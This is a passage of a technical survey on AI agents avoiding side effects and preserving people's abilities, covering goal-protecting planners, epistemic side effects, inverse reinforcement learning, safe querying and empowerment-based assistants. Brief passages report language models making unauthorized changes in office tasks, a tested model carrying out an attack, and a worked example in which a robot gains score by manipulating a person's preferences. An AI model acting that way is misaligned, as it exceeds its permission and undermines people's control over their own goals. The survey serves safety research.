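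The designer lists the goals or plans to protect and gives each a weight. A plan's score is the total weight of the listed items it ruins. If the weights are the probabilities that the next agent will pursue each goal, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to block that agent. The designer can also give weight to a goal that nobody is expected to choose, such as leaving by a back door that nobody routinely uses, to keep people free to choose it.

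In their worked example, a robot truck must reach a factory on a small grid and leaves oil in every cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash in a fountain. If each goal has a weight of 1, driving straight to the factory scores 3 because it blocks all three. The truck can also clean up to three cells. A plan that includes cleaning still lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, so its goal score is 1. But the raccoon has to take a new route, so the score for ruined plans is 2.

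To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues rewrite the problem so that an ordinary cost-minimizing planner can solve it. The version that protects goals works as follows:

1. The truck's own actions cost nothing. When it has reached the factory, a bookkeeping action copies the state.
2. For each protected goal, the planner restores the copy and looks for a way to reach the goal using that animal's actions. If it finds one, it ticks the goal off for free.
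3. If there is no way, the planner can tick the goal off only by paying its weight.
4. The planner finishes when every goal has a tick.

Driving straight has a cost of 3 and the cleaning plan has a cost of 1, so the planner chooses the cleaning plan. The truck then carries out only the steps before the copy. Klassen and colleagues prove that the lowest-cost solution always begins with a plan with the lowest possible score. To protect plans instead of goals, they work backwards from each goal to find the facts that must hold for the last step of the plan to succeed, then for the last two steps, and so on. The plan still works if the final state satisfies any of these sets of facts.

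This method has no counterpart to λ, because it doesn't penalize the truck's effort. The truck must reach the factory even if that blocks everyone else, and it will take a detour of any length to avoid blocking one more goal.

The experiments covered the wildlife problem and nine others adapted from planning competitions. The agents in those nine, as Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues explain in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, are aircraft carrying passengers, hoists storing crates, and robots painting floor tiles that no robot can stand on afterwards. Added up over the ten problems, the results were:

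| What the planner minimized | Unrequested changes | Plans ruined, of 52 | Goals blocked, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Unrequested changes | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Ruined plans | – | 11 | – |
| Blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Minimizing change was a poor substitute for protecting abilities. In the wildlife problem, it reduced the number of changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. In one floor-painting problem, it reduced them from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. The problems are small, and the researchers chose them because the agents could easily get in each other's way, so the totals are little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

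The protection was slow to compute. Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, whereas protecting goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, plus up to 17 seconds to rewrite the problem. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in one crate problem by adding irrelevant ones, planning time rose from 16 to 54 seconds for protecting goals and from 6 to 159 seconds for protecting plans, while ordinary planning stayed at 0.4 seconds. The researchers attribute part of the slowness to a crude step that writes out every action for every combination of objects, which later work could improve.

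A more basic limit is that the planner checks each goal from the same saved state. If two people need the last battery, it counts both as able to reach their goals, although only one can use the battery. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't consider sequences of goals.

### Objects where nobody will look for them

In this planning framework, a goal counts as achievable if some plan would reach it, even if the person can't know which plan that is. If a robot moves a jar to a different cupboard, the jar is still within reach, but the jar's owner may look in the old place and give up. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title phrase for changes to what someone knows or believes that weren't part of the agent's objective.

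Moving the jar makes a true belief false. An agent can also cause ignorance, for example by changing a password. Even a true belief can do harm. In one of their examples, a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open. Bob doesn't know there is a pandemic, so he goes there and catches a disease.

The considerate objective used value functions that depend only on the state. A person who can't see everything chooses actions based on what they have observed, so Klassen and colleagues use a value that depends on both:

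$$B(h, s') = \sum_V P(V)\,V(h, s')$$

Here $h$ is the history of the person's observations, which determines what they will do, and $s'$ is the state the robot leaves, which determines what happens when they do it. If the robot moves the jar without the person seeing, $s'$ changes but $h$ doesn't. The person still walks to the old cupboard, and the value falls by the amount lost on the wasted trip.

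They tested this bonus in a kitchen with utensils in a corner cupboard and dishes in a cupboard on the right. The robot needed the utensils and dishes to cook, and could leave them in either cupboard. The person came in later, hadn't seen any of this, and couldn't see into closed cupboards. The robot treated the person as equally likely to want utensils or dishes. In a second test, the robot's shortest path knocked over a "Wet Floor" sign. In a third, the robot could leave a cupboard open and reveal food that had expired. The table gives the person's loss of reward.

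| Robot's bonus | Person wants dishes | Person wants utensils | Person wants dishes, checks one cupboard | Wet floor | Expired food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | Task fails | 10 | 8 |
| Assumes the person sees everything | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Uses what the person observes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot in the second row moved everything to the right-hand cupboard, which would have been the most convenient place for someone who knew about it. It also knocked over the sign, since a person who can see that the floor is wet doesn't need one. The robot in the last row put everything back, walked around the sign and closed the cupboard.

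The robot's considerate behavior depended on a large weight on the person's gain. Compared with leaving everything in the corner cupboard, the robot lost 4 by putting everything back, and the person gained 7 with probability one half, or 3.5 on average. The robot would not have put everything back at a weight of 1, but the researchers set the weight, α₂, to 4.01. They also wrote the person's possible policies by hand.

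The expired food example is an awkward success, because the robot protected the person by keeping them ignorant. The bonus measures how well the person will do, so it doesn't penalize a false belief that does them no harm, and it rewards one that makes them better off. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, an earlier version by Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, warns that systems built to manage people's mental states could become oppressive, like a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

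Alternatively, a designer can specify the beliefs themselves. *Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023) lets a designer ask a planner to reach its goal and, where possible, leave everyone with correct beliefs. The test problems involve agents who spread secrets, sometimes falsely. In one problem with eight agents, the preference for true beliefs lengthened the plan from 5 actions to 17 and the planning time from 25 seconds to 60. The plan satisfied 37 of 64 preferences, though a better plan existed. The designer can also ask for misconceptions, and the planner produced 28 in the same problem.

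Hand-written rules may no longer be needed to track beliefs. Klassen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a sufficiently advanced language model might predict what people would believe. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on written records of simulated households, asking where each person believed the objects were. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered correctly 99.4% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 94.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.2%. Claude identified the objects' real locations with 99% accuracy. Its main difficulty was with people who had received no new evidence and so should have kept their old belief, such as someone whose jar was moved while they were out. It was wrong in 35.7% of these cases.

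The best of these scores suggest that a robot with a good written record of who saw what could now work out most such beliefs. But the right answers came from fixed rules about how evidence changes beliefs, whereas real people also forget things and jump to conclusions.

A robot that can talk can tell people what they are wrong about, which takes less work than putting everything back. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026), a robot estimates which objects a person is wrong about, and a language model picks the ones that matter for the person's activity so that the robot can mention them. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief until the belief blocks the person's task, and then fetches the object or does the missing step.

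### What the designer has to supply

Each method needs different information in advance:

| What the method protects | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Options | The states where each skill can start, and how likely someone is to attempt it |
| Goals | A model of every agent's actions, and a weighted list of goals |
| Plans | The same model, and a plan for each listed goal |
| Returns of people with limited knowledge | Their possible value functions, and what they can observe |
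| Beliefs | A model of how actions change beliefs, and the beliefs to protect |

In the workshop version of the epistemic paper, Klassen and colleagues propose a way to compute the value functions. The robot would sample possible reward functions for the person, learn a policy for each by simulation and estimate how well that policy does. But for this method, they assume that the robot and the person have equivalent actions available, which wasn't true of the tall agent and the short cook.

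A planning model also needs the right facts, because the planner can't count a broken vase if the model has no fact for it. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* extends the concern about incomplete objectives to planners that learn their models from data. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting a list of goals may disturb more of its surroundings and block goals that aren't on the list. For example, the truck might spare the beaver and the raccoon by driving through the territory of an animal the designer forgot to list.

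A designer can instead list the changes the agent is allowed to make. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the authorized changes for each of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It tests 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, where the models should have asked a question before changing anything. Instructions to seek confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52–71% in three models, but lowered task success by 13–17 percentage points.

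A list of permitted changes is easier to check than a list of other people's goals, and the designer can write it without knowing who else is affected. However, checking changes against the list doesn't measure whether anyone has lost an ability. An extra comment on a colleague's ticket breaks the rules even if it helps the colleague, but an authorized change to a meeting time that makes the colleague's plans for the day impossible does not.

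## When the agent misjudges what others can do or want

An agent that protects other people's abilities relies on estimates of what those people want and can do. In most experiments so far, researchers gave the agent correct estimates. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that an agent with an inaccurate distribution over value functions may fail to accommodate others or even harm them.

The workshop robot can misjudge the person in several ways. Suppose the person needs the key and can reach the high hook only with some trouble, so the losses are the same as before. The penalty counts the person's expected loss, and λ is 1. The table gives the scores the robot would calculate under different beliefs, with its choice in bold.

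| What the robot believes | Keep the key | Coded lock | High hook | Low hook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 2 | 1.5 | 7 | **8** |
| The person needs the key with probability 0.1 | **9.2** | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8 |
| The person is tall | 2 | 1.5 | **9** | 8 |
| The coded lock keeps nobody out | 2 | **9.5** | 7 | 8 |

### Wrong probabilities

If the robot assigns a probability $p$ of 0.1 to the person needing the key, it expects the person to lose 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 if it keeps the key, so it keeps it. In general, the penalty for an ending is λ × $p$ × the loss to a person who needs the key. Only the product λ$p$ matters, so a probability that is ten times too low has the same effect as a λ that is ten times too small. The robot uses the high hook once λ$p$ exceeds 1/6 and the low hook once it exceeds 1/2. At $p$ = 0.1, it hangs the key low only if λ exceeds 5.

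A designer who knew about the error could make λ ten times larger. But the robot probably misjudges some people and goals more than others, and a larger λ would make it far too cautious about the ones it judges correctly.

A low probability can be correct. If the person needs the key only one day in ten, using the low hook gives up 2 units of task reward to prevent an average loss of 0.8. At λ = 1, the robot is right to keep the key, even though the person can't work on the day they need it. If the robot wrongly assumed they always needed the key, it would waste effort using the low hook every day.

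### Wrong beliefs about abilities

If the robot thinks the person is tall, it expects the high hook not to hinder them at all. That ending then scores 9 at every λ, so the designer can't correct the error by raising λ. The agent that considered only its own abilities made similar mistakes with the allergic cook and the short cook in the kitchen.

Some doubt about the person's height would help. If the robot assigned a probability of 0.9 to the person being tall, it would expect a loss of 0.2 from using the high hook, and it would use the low hook for λ above 5. If the robot considers a loss impossible, the penalty does not protect the person against it at any λ.

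Errors like this can do more damage when the designer both penalizes harm and rewards help. If the key already hangs on the low hook and the robot doesn't need it, a penalty on losses gives the robot no reason to touch it. If the robot also earns a bonus for the person's average return, it might move the key to the high hook because it wrongly thinks that hook is more convenient.

### Misjudging harm and giving it no weight

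A robot that gives the penalty no weight (λ = 0) keeps the key, and so does a robot that is certain nobody needs it. Better information would change only the second robot's choice. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model which had carried out an attack during a test often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. If the model had the same view while it was attacking, a better estimate of the harm would not have stopped it.

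### Why optimization makes errors worse

Even estimates that are right on average can lead to too much harm, because the robot chooses the action with the best estimated score. Suppose it can finish a job in ten ways, all with the same task reward and all causing the person a loss of 4. The robot estimates each loss separately and is equally likely to get 2 or 6. The chance that it underestimates at least one loss is $1 - (1/2)^{10}$, or 99.9%, and it then picks one of the options it has underestimated. It therefore almost always causes twice the harm it expects. With only one option, it would do so half the time.

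A more capable agent can think of more plans, so this problem gets worse with capability unless its estimates of harm improve too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same effect in AI systems trained on human preference data. It writes the learned reward as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is how acceptable an output really is and $s$ is an irrelevant feature that the preference data happened to reward. Optimizing $r$ pushes the system toward outputs with a high $s$, whether or not they are acceptable.

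### People who don't act optimally

A designer can estimate a person's value function by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that look for the reward function that best explains someone's behavior. They need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is called Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

The person is more likely to take actions with higher Q-values, and β measures how reliably they do so. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best action.

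Because β multiplies the Q-value, an observer can't tell from choices alone whether someone cares little or chooses carelessly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that assuming the wrong β simply rescales the inferred reward. If the person's true β is a quarter of what the robot assumes, the robot infers that the workshop is worth 2 to them instead of 8. At λ = 1, keeping the key then scores 8, the high hook 8.5 and the low hook 8, so the robot hangs the key high. The robot therefore protects an erratic person less than a methodical one who wants the same thing.

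A person's systematic mistakes can mislead the robot about their goals. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who plans only a few steps ahead and goes to a nearby reward without noticing a better one farther away. A robot that assumes they considered both will conclude that the distant reward isn't much better. In the paper's experiments, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the robot's inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Some kinds of irrationality even made inference easier when the robot knew about them.

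But the robot usually doesn't know what a person wants or believes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that there is no simple way to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes, and notes that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean the person wanted to fail. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) tries to infer preferences, false beliefs and biases together, and finds that a few actions often fit several explanations. For example, someone who walks past the workshop may not need the tools, or may think the workshop is closed.

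Researchers disagree somewhat about how much these errors matter. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that a model of a person can be nearly right and still lead to an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But in its simulations of various biases, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude more pessimistically that very mild errors in the model can cause very large ones in the reward. These proofs show that large errors are possible but don't establish how often real people's habits cause them.

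Better models of people do help. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their model lets the number of steps people plan ahead vary with the situation. On new episodes, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. The model still mispredicted about three in ten actions, and a model can predict actions well even when the reward it infers is wrong.

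People also change as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a learner whose average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks toward zero. An observer can identify the best action for such a learner by guessing that it is the learner's most recent one. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how large the rewards are.

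An impact penalty needs those sizes. Someone who always picks the hammer evidently prefers it, but an observer can't tell from this whether losing it would lower their reward by 1 or 8. The researchers show that an observer can recover the sizes if the learner's choices follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β, the learner's reward estimates become accurate over time, and the observer knows the sum of the rewards. The observer can then infer how much worse a tool is from how often the learner picks it.

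### Effects the model leaves out

A robot that understands the person perfectly can still mispredict the consequences of its own actions. In the last row of the table, the robot's model omits that a coded lock keeps other people out, so the robot expects no loss from the lock, which scores 9.5 at every λ. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a similar case in which an agent pushes a box over a rug because its model doesn't include the dirt this leaves. The paper proposes that the agent learn from the user's feedback, or that people rearrange the environment to prevent the damage, which here could mean rolling up the rug.

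Models learned from data add new opportunities for error. People who write a planning model by hand usually write the goal along with it, so they know what the model covers. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* lists six ways in which a person can end up giving a planner an incomplete goal:

- They don't realize that an effect is possible.
- They misunderstand the model's terms, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".
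- They don't know which facts the model includes, so they can't mention them.
- The model has no fact for the effect.
- The model wrongly treats the effect as impossible, and they rely on it.
- They expect the system to fill in common sense, such as not injuring people.

Penalizing losses in other people's abilities can help when the person giving the task forgets to mention an effect that the agent's model predicts correctly, but not when the model leaves the effect out or treats it as impossible. Even an explicit instruction to avoid the effect would fail if the model wrongly ruled it out. According to the paper, learned models have an advantage because they may include many more facts than a person would write down. The paper recommends that these models learn more of an action's effects than the task requires, and suggests that systems monitor for side effects while carrying out a plan.

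More experience won't necessarily correct a bad model. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyzes agents that learn from data produced by their own actions when none of the models they consider is true. They settle on whichever wrong model fits their data best. For example, after installing the coded lock, the workshop robot would see that the person never used the tools. Its model doesn't include the possibility that someone is locked out, so it might conclude that the person didn't want the tools, which would lower $p$ and weaken the penalty further.

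### Preferences that the agent can change

So far, the person's goals have been fixed, but an agent that talks to people can influence what they want. Suppose the robot could persuade the person to take the day off, at a cost of 0.5 in task reward, and then keep the key. If the robot measures the person's loss by their new preferences, the loss is zero and the plan scores 9.5, more than any honest ending. If it uses their original preferences, the loss is 8 and the plan scores 1.5.

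The designer can remove this incentive by always using the preferences the person had before the robot acted. But the robot would then keep protecting plans the person had dropped for their own good reasons. A better rule would distinguish manipulation from ordinary changes of mind, but none of the formulas so far can do this.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) studies a milder kind of influence. Its robot chooses actions that lead to situations where the person's next move will reveal their goal. The workshop robot could do this by holding out the key to see whether the person takes it. The method assumes the person's goal doesn't change during the interaction, and the researchers leave such changes to future work.

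### Planning for the worst case

One response to uncertain probabilities is to ignore them and penalize the largest loss the robot considers possible, as the worst-case bonus does. In the workshop, a robot at λ = 1 would then hang the key low even if it gave a probability of only 0.1 that the person needed the key, or if it was 90% sure the person was tall.

This protects the person from a wrong probability as long as the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. It doesn't help if the robot has ruled out a short person or left the lock's effect out of its model. It can also make the robot give up far more task reward than the protection is worth. If the chance that anyone needs the key is really one in a thousand, the robot gives up 2 units of task reward to prevent an expected loss of 0.008. Adding possibilities to cover more people also makes it more likely that a far-fetched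 one will determine what the robot does.

### Asking before changing things

Asking a question can lower the robot's score by much less. At $p$ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the robot's best score without asking is 9.2. If it asks first, it can expect to keep the key nine times in ten, for a score of 10, and use the low hook otherwise, for a score of 8. The average is 9.8, so the answer is worth 0.6. But if the robot wrongly puts the probability at 0.001, it will value the answer at only 0.006, and its mistake will also keep it from asking whenever a question would lower its score by more than that.

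*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) avoids this problem by not using probabilities. It describes the world as a set of features, such as the state of each door, and divides them into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The agent treats features in the last group as forbidden until the person permits a change.

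In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and the quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other routes all require opening a door, and two of them also require moving a box. The robot first works out which features could matter by finding the best plan under different combinations of permissions. None of these plans involves a third box or an outside door, so the robot doesn't ask about them.

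The agent may then ask one question about at most $k$ features. It chooses the question that minimizes how much worse off it could be, in the worst case, than if it had asked the best alternative. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm always found the best question by this standard. A faster method that added features greedily did about as well when $k$ was small but fell behind when there were many relevant features.

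A badly chosen question can't make the agent less safe, because the agent still changes only what the person has permitted. Sometimes no plan is permitted yet. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives a method for finding a permitted plan, or proving that none exists, while asking about as few features as possible.

The guarantee assumes that the agent knows every feature and every effect of its actions, so the robot that doesn't know what its lock does would have no reason to ask about it. Permissions also contain less information than values. Permission to move the key doesn't tell the robot how much harder the high hook is to reach.

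Other methods choose questions by looking for gaps in what people have demonstrated. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. The model gives each feature its own β, and the demonstrations depend on β times the feature's importance, so a low value of either produces the same behavior.

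The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the demonstrator either considers or ignores the feature. It then names the features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that consider them. In simulation and with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than random questions or passive observation. The robot needs a list of features that might matter, which a language model helps to narrow down, and it can't ask about features missing from that list.

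Agents may also need training to ask questions at all. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares ways of training small language-model agents on examples of what not to do. On new tasks with an ambiguous contact, none of the trained versions learned to ask. The paper concludes that agents have to learn to ask from examples of good questions.

### Reading preferences from a room

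People can also leave behind evidence of their preferences. If a room has a fragile vase in the middle and people have walked around it for years, they probably want it intact. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). It searches for the reward function that makes the current state most likely, taking into account everything a person might have done before the robot arrived. The robot then maximizes a weighted sum of this inferred reward and its task reward.

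They compared their algorithm with an agent that had only the task reward, one that was penalized for any change, and one that used Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability penalty. The table shows which agents behaved as Alice wanted.

| Agent | Vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries | Distant vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | no | no | no | no | no |
| Penalty on any change | yes | no | no | no | yes |
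| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Inference from the state | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

In Toy train, the agent that penalized any change broke the train to stop it from moving. In Batteries, the train was still running and one of two batteries was gone. The new algorithm inferred that Alice had used the battery to keep the train going, so the robot put in the other one when it was needed. Both impact penalties discouraged replacing the battery because they counted it as a side effect. The robot also picked apples without any task reward, because it found two in a basket. Shah and colleagues question whether this behavior is desirable, since a robot might do the task it has inferred instead of the one Alice gave it.

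The robot broke the distant vase because it had no evidence about whether Alice cared about it. Her route had never gone near the vase, so she would have left it intact either way. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and it avoided the vase.

The algorithm also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If the robot assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to avoid, but it may conclude that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps doesn't much want apples. The experiments gave the robot an exact model of the environment and hand-written features, which a robot in a real home wouldn't have.

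Some preferences leave no such evidence. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that they want it. It would also miss the preferences of people who have had no chance to arrange a room. If the short cook has never been allowed to choose where the salt goes, a robot that studies the shelves will learn only what the tall cook prefers.

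### When a person can't correct the robot

A robot that infers a person's goal from their behavior can be so sure of the wrong goal that nothing the person does will change its conclusion. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) demonstrates this with a person and a robot who take turns building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person wants either both remaining blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top.

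Suppose they want both at the side, and they put the next block there. The robot assumes that people choose evenly between equally good moves. Someone who wanted one block in each place could have started with either, so the robot considers this move half as likely under that goal. If its initial probability for the true goal was $b$, its new probability is

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

For $b$ = 0.3 this is 0.46, so the robot still favors the wrong goal and puts the last block on top. If the person instead puts their block on top, the robot puts the last one at the side. Either way the shape is wrong, and this happens whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal.

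The remedy is for the robot to assume that the person is trying to communicate. Someone who wanted one block in each place could make that clear by putting theirs on top. If they put it at the side instead, they must want both blocks there, and the robot builds the right shape no matter how unsure it was at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works when each goal has its own signal and sending it leaves the person no worse off. Their algorithm checks these conditions before it relies on the signals.

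As the paper argues, the robot becomes more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate, but responsiveness can also cause mistakes. Suppose the robot is right that 90% of people want one block in each place, and people choose between equally good moves without thinking about the robot. Half of that 90% put their block at the side, and the robot misreads this as a signal, so it builds the wrong shape 45% of the time. The original robot ignores everyone and is wrong only 10% of the time. The new method gives people more control over the robot only if they know how it will interpret their actions.

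## Protecting people whose goals are unknown

A robot can avoid misjudging a person's goal by not guessing it, and instead trying to leave the person able to do many different things. Such a method is goal-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't rely on knowing which goals a person has. The robot still has to predict what people can do and what their actions lead to, so a wrong belief about someone's height or about a lock can mislead it as badly as it would a robot that guesses goals.

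### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a single objective that would suit any animal or robot. Sugar helps a bacterium, high rank helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, and they argued that all three help by giving their owner more options. Their measure, empowerment, comes from information theory. It treats an agent's actions as a message and the agent's later sensor readings as the signal that arrives. The more those readings could reveal about the actions, the more influence the agent has:

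$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,\,s'} p(a)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{p(s'\mid s)}$$

Here $a$ is a sequence of actions, $s'$ is what the agent observes afterwards, and $p(s'\mid s)$ is the probability of $s'$ averaged over the action sequences. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences, but the agent doesn't have to follow the distribution that gives the maximum. If each action sequence has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results.

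Suppose the person in the workshop can build any of three things or go home with nothing. With the key within reach, they can bring about four results, so their empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the robot keeps the key or sets a code on the door, every plan ends with the person going home with nothing, so their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A penalty on this loss would apply to the coded lock even without any information about what the person wanted to build. It would treat the two hooks the same unless the person was short of time, because all four results remain possible with the key on either one. Unreliable actions add less empowerment. A switch that does the opposite of what the person intended one time in ten gives them 0.53 bits instead of the 1 bit a reliable switch would give.

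Klyubin and colleagues measured an agent's own empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) traces how later researchers applied the idea to people. In 2017, Salge and Polani proposed three rules to replace Asimov's laws of robotics, one of which was to keep the human's empowerment high. In 2020, Du and colleagues added human empowerment to an assistant's reward. Because empowerment is hard to compute exactly, they instead measured the variety of final states a person would reach by acting at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) described altruism as preserving another agent's choice, and also measured that choice by the variety of states the agent could reach.

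Myers and colleagues (2024) defined effective empowerment by replacing the hypothetical best way of choosing with the person's actual behavior, which a neural network can learn from records. They also linked it to goals by proving that if rewards are spread uniformly over the states, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on an agent's average reward. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) restates this result. The bound depends on the assumption of uniform rewards, but people don't care equally about every state of the world.

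Song and colleagues measured the empowerment of AI agents, not people, but they showed that a program can estimate empowerment from text. In two small games, their estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. Agents with more empowerment also tended to do better on tasks. In both games the goals were random, as the theory assumes.

Measuring only one person's empowerment leaves out everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines the harm this can do to a bystander.

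### An assistant that stops before a decision

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Long suggestions often start well but later include a wrong decision, which the programmer has to find and fix. The paper's method, Empower, trains the assistant to stop after writing the obvious part.

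It relies on a simple inequality. The information that the programmer's next words carry about the finished program can't exceed the uncertainty about those words. If anyone could guess the next line, typing it gives the programmer almost no influence, so the assistant may as well do it. The training data comes from finished programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Use a language model to compute the probability of the text that actually follows, one word or symbol at a time.
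3. Keep the longest continuation whose total probability stays above $2^{-\eta}$, where η is a threshold the designer sets.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop.

The simulated tests used η = 0.32, which puts the cutoff at about 0.8. If the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.6, their combined probability is 0.92 after three words and 0.55 after four, so the assistant learns to suggest three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. Nobody has to rate suggestions or say what the program is for.

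Unpredictability is only loosely connected to empowerment, because the inequality sets an upper limit on empowerment but no lower one. Predictable text gives the programmer little influence, but unpredictable text may also give them little. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and have no effect on what the program does. Empower therefore leaves people the choices that are hard to predict, which only partly overlap with the choices that matter.

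Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 others. A second language model wrote the training solutions and played the programmer in the tests, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding up to ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of its own. The other assistants were untrained models, with and without a cap on length, and models trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The table shows how often the finished program passed all its tests.

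| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in every row, although its 2-point lead in the fifth row is within the margin of error. The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but the full results show gains near that size only for Llama-3.1-8B. With the two Qwen assistants, Empower at best roughly doubled the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning.

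Ellis and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on a Python problem for 25 minutes alone, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One was an Empower assistant with η = 4, and the other was the same model without training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
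| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. People apparently liked an assistant that interrupted them less and left them less to delete. The study can't separate the effect of stopping at the right places from the effect of making shorter suggestions, since the untrained assistant's suggestions were nearly twice as long. The simulated tests are better evidence on that point, because Empower also beat the assistants with shorter length limits.

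Neither test measured whether people kept any ability they might otherwise have lost. The programmers could reject every suggestion, so even the worst assistant could waste their time but couldn't take away any of their options. Ellis and colleagues note that they tested only competition-style problems. An agent that writes whole programs unattended would also need another way to tell which decisions to leave open, because it doesn't wait for the person's next word.

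### Counting goals a person could attain

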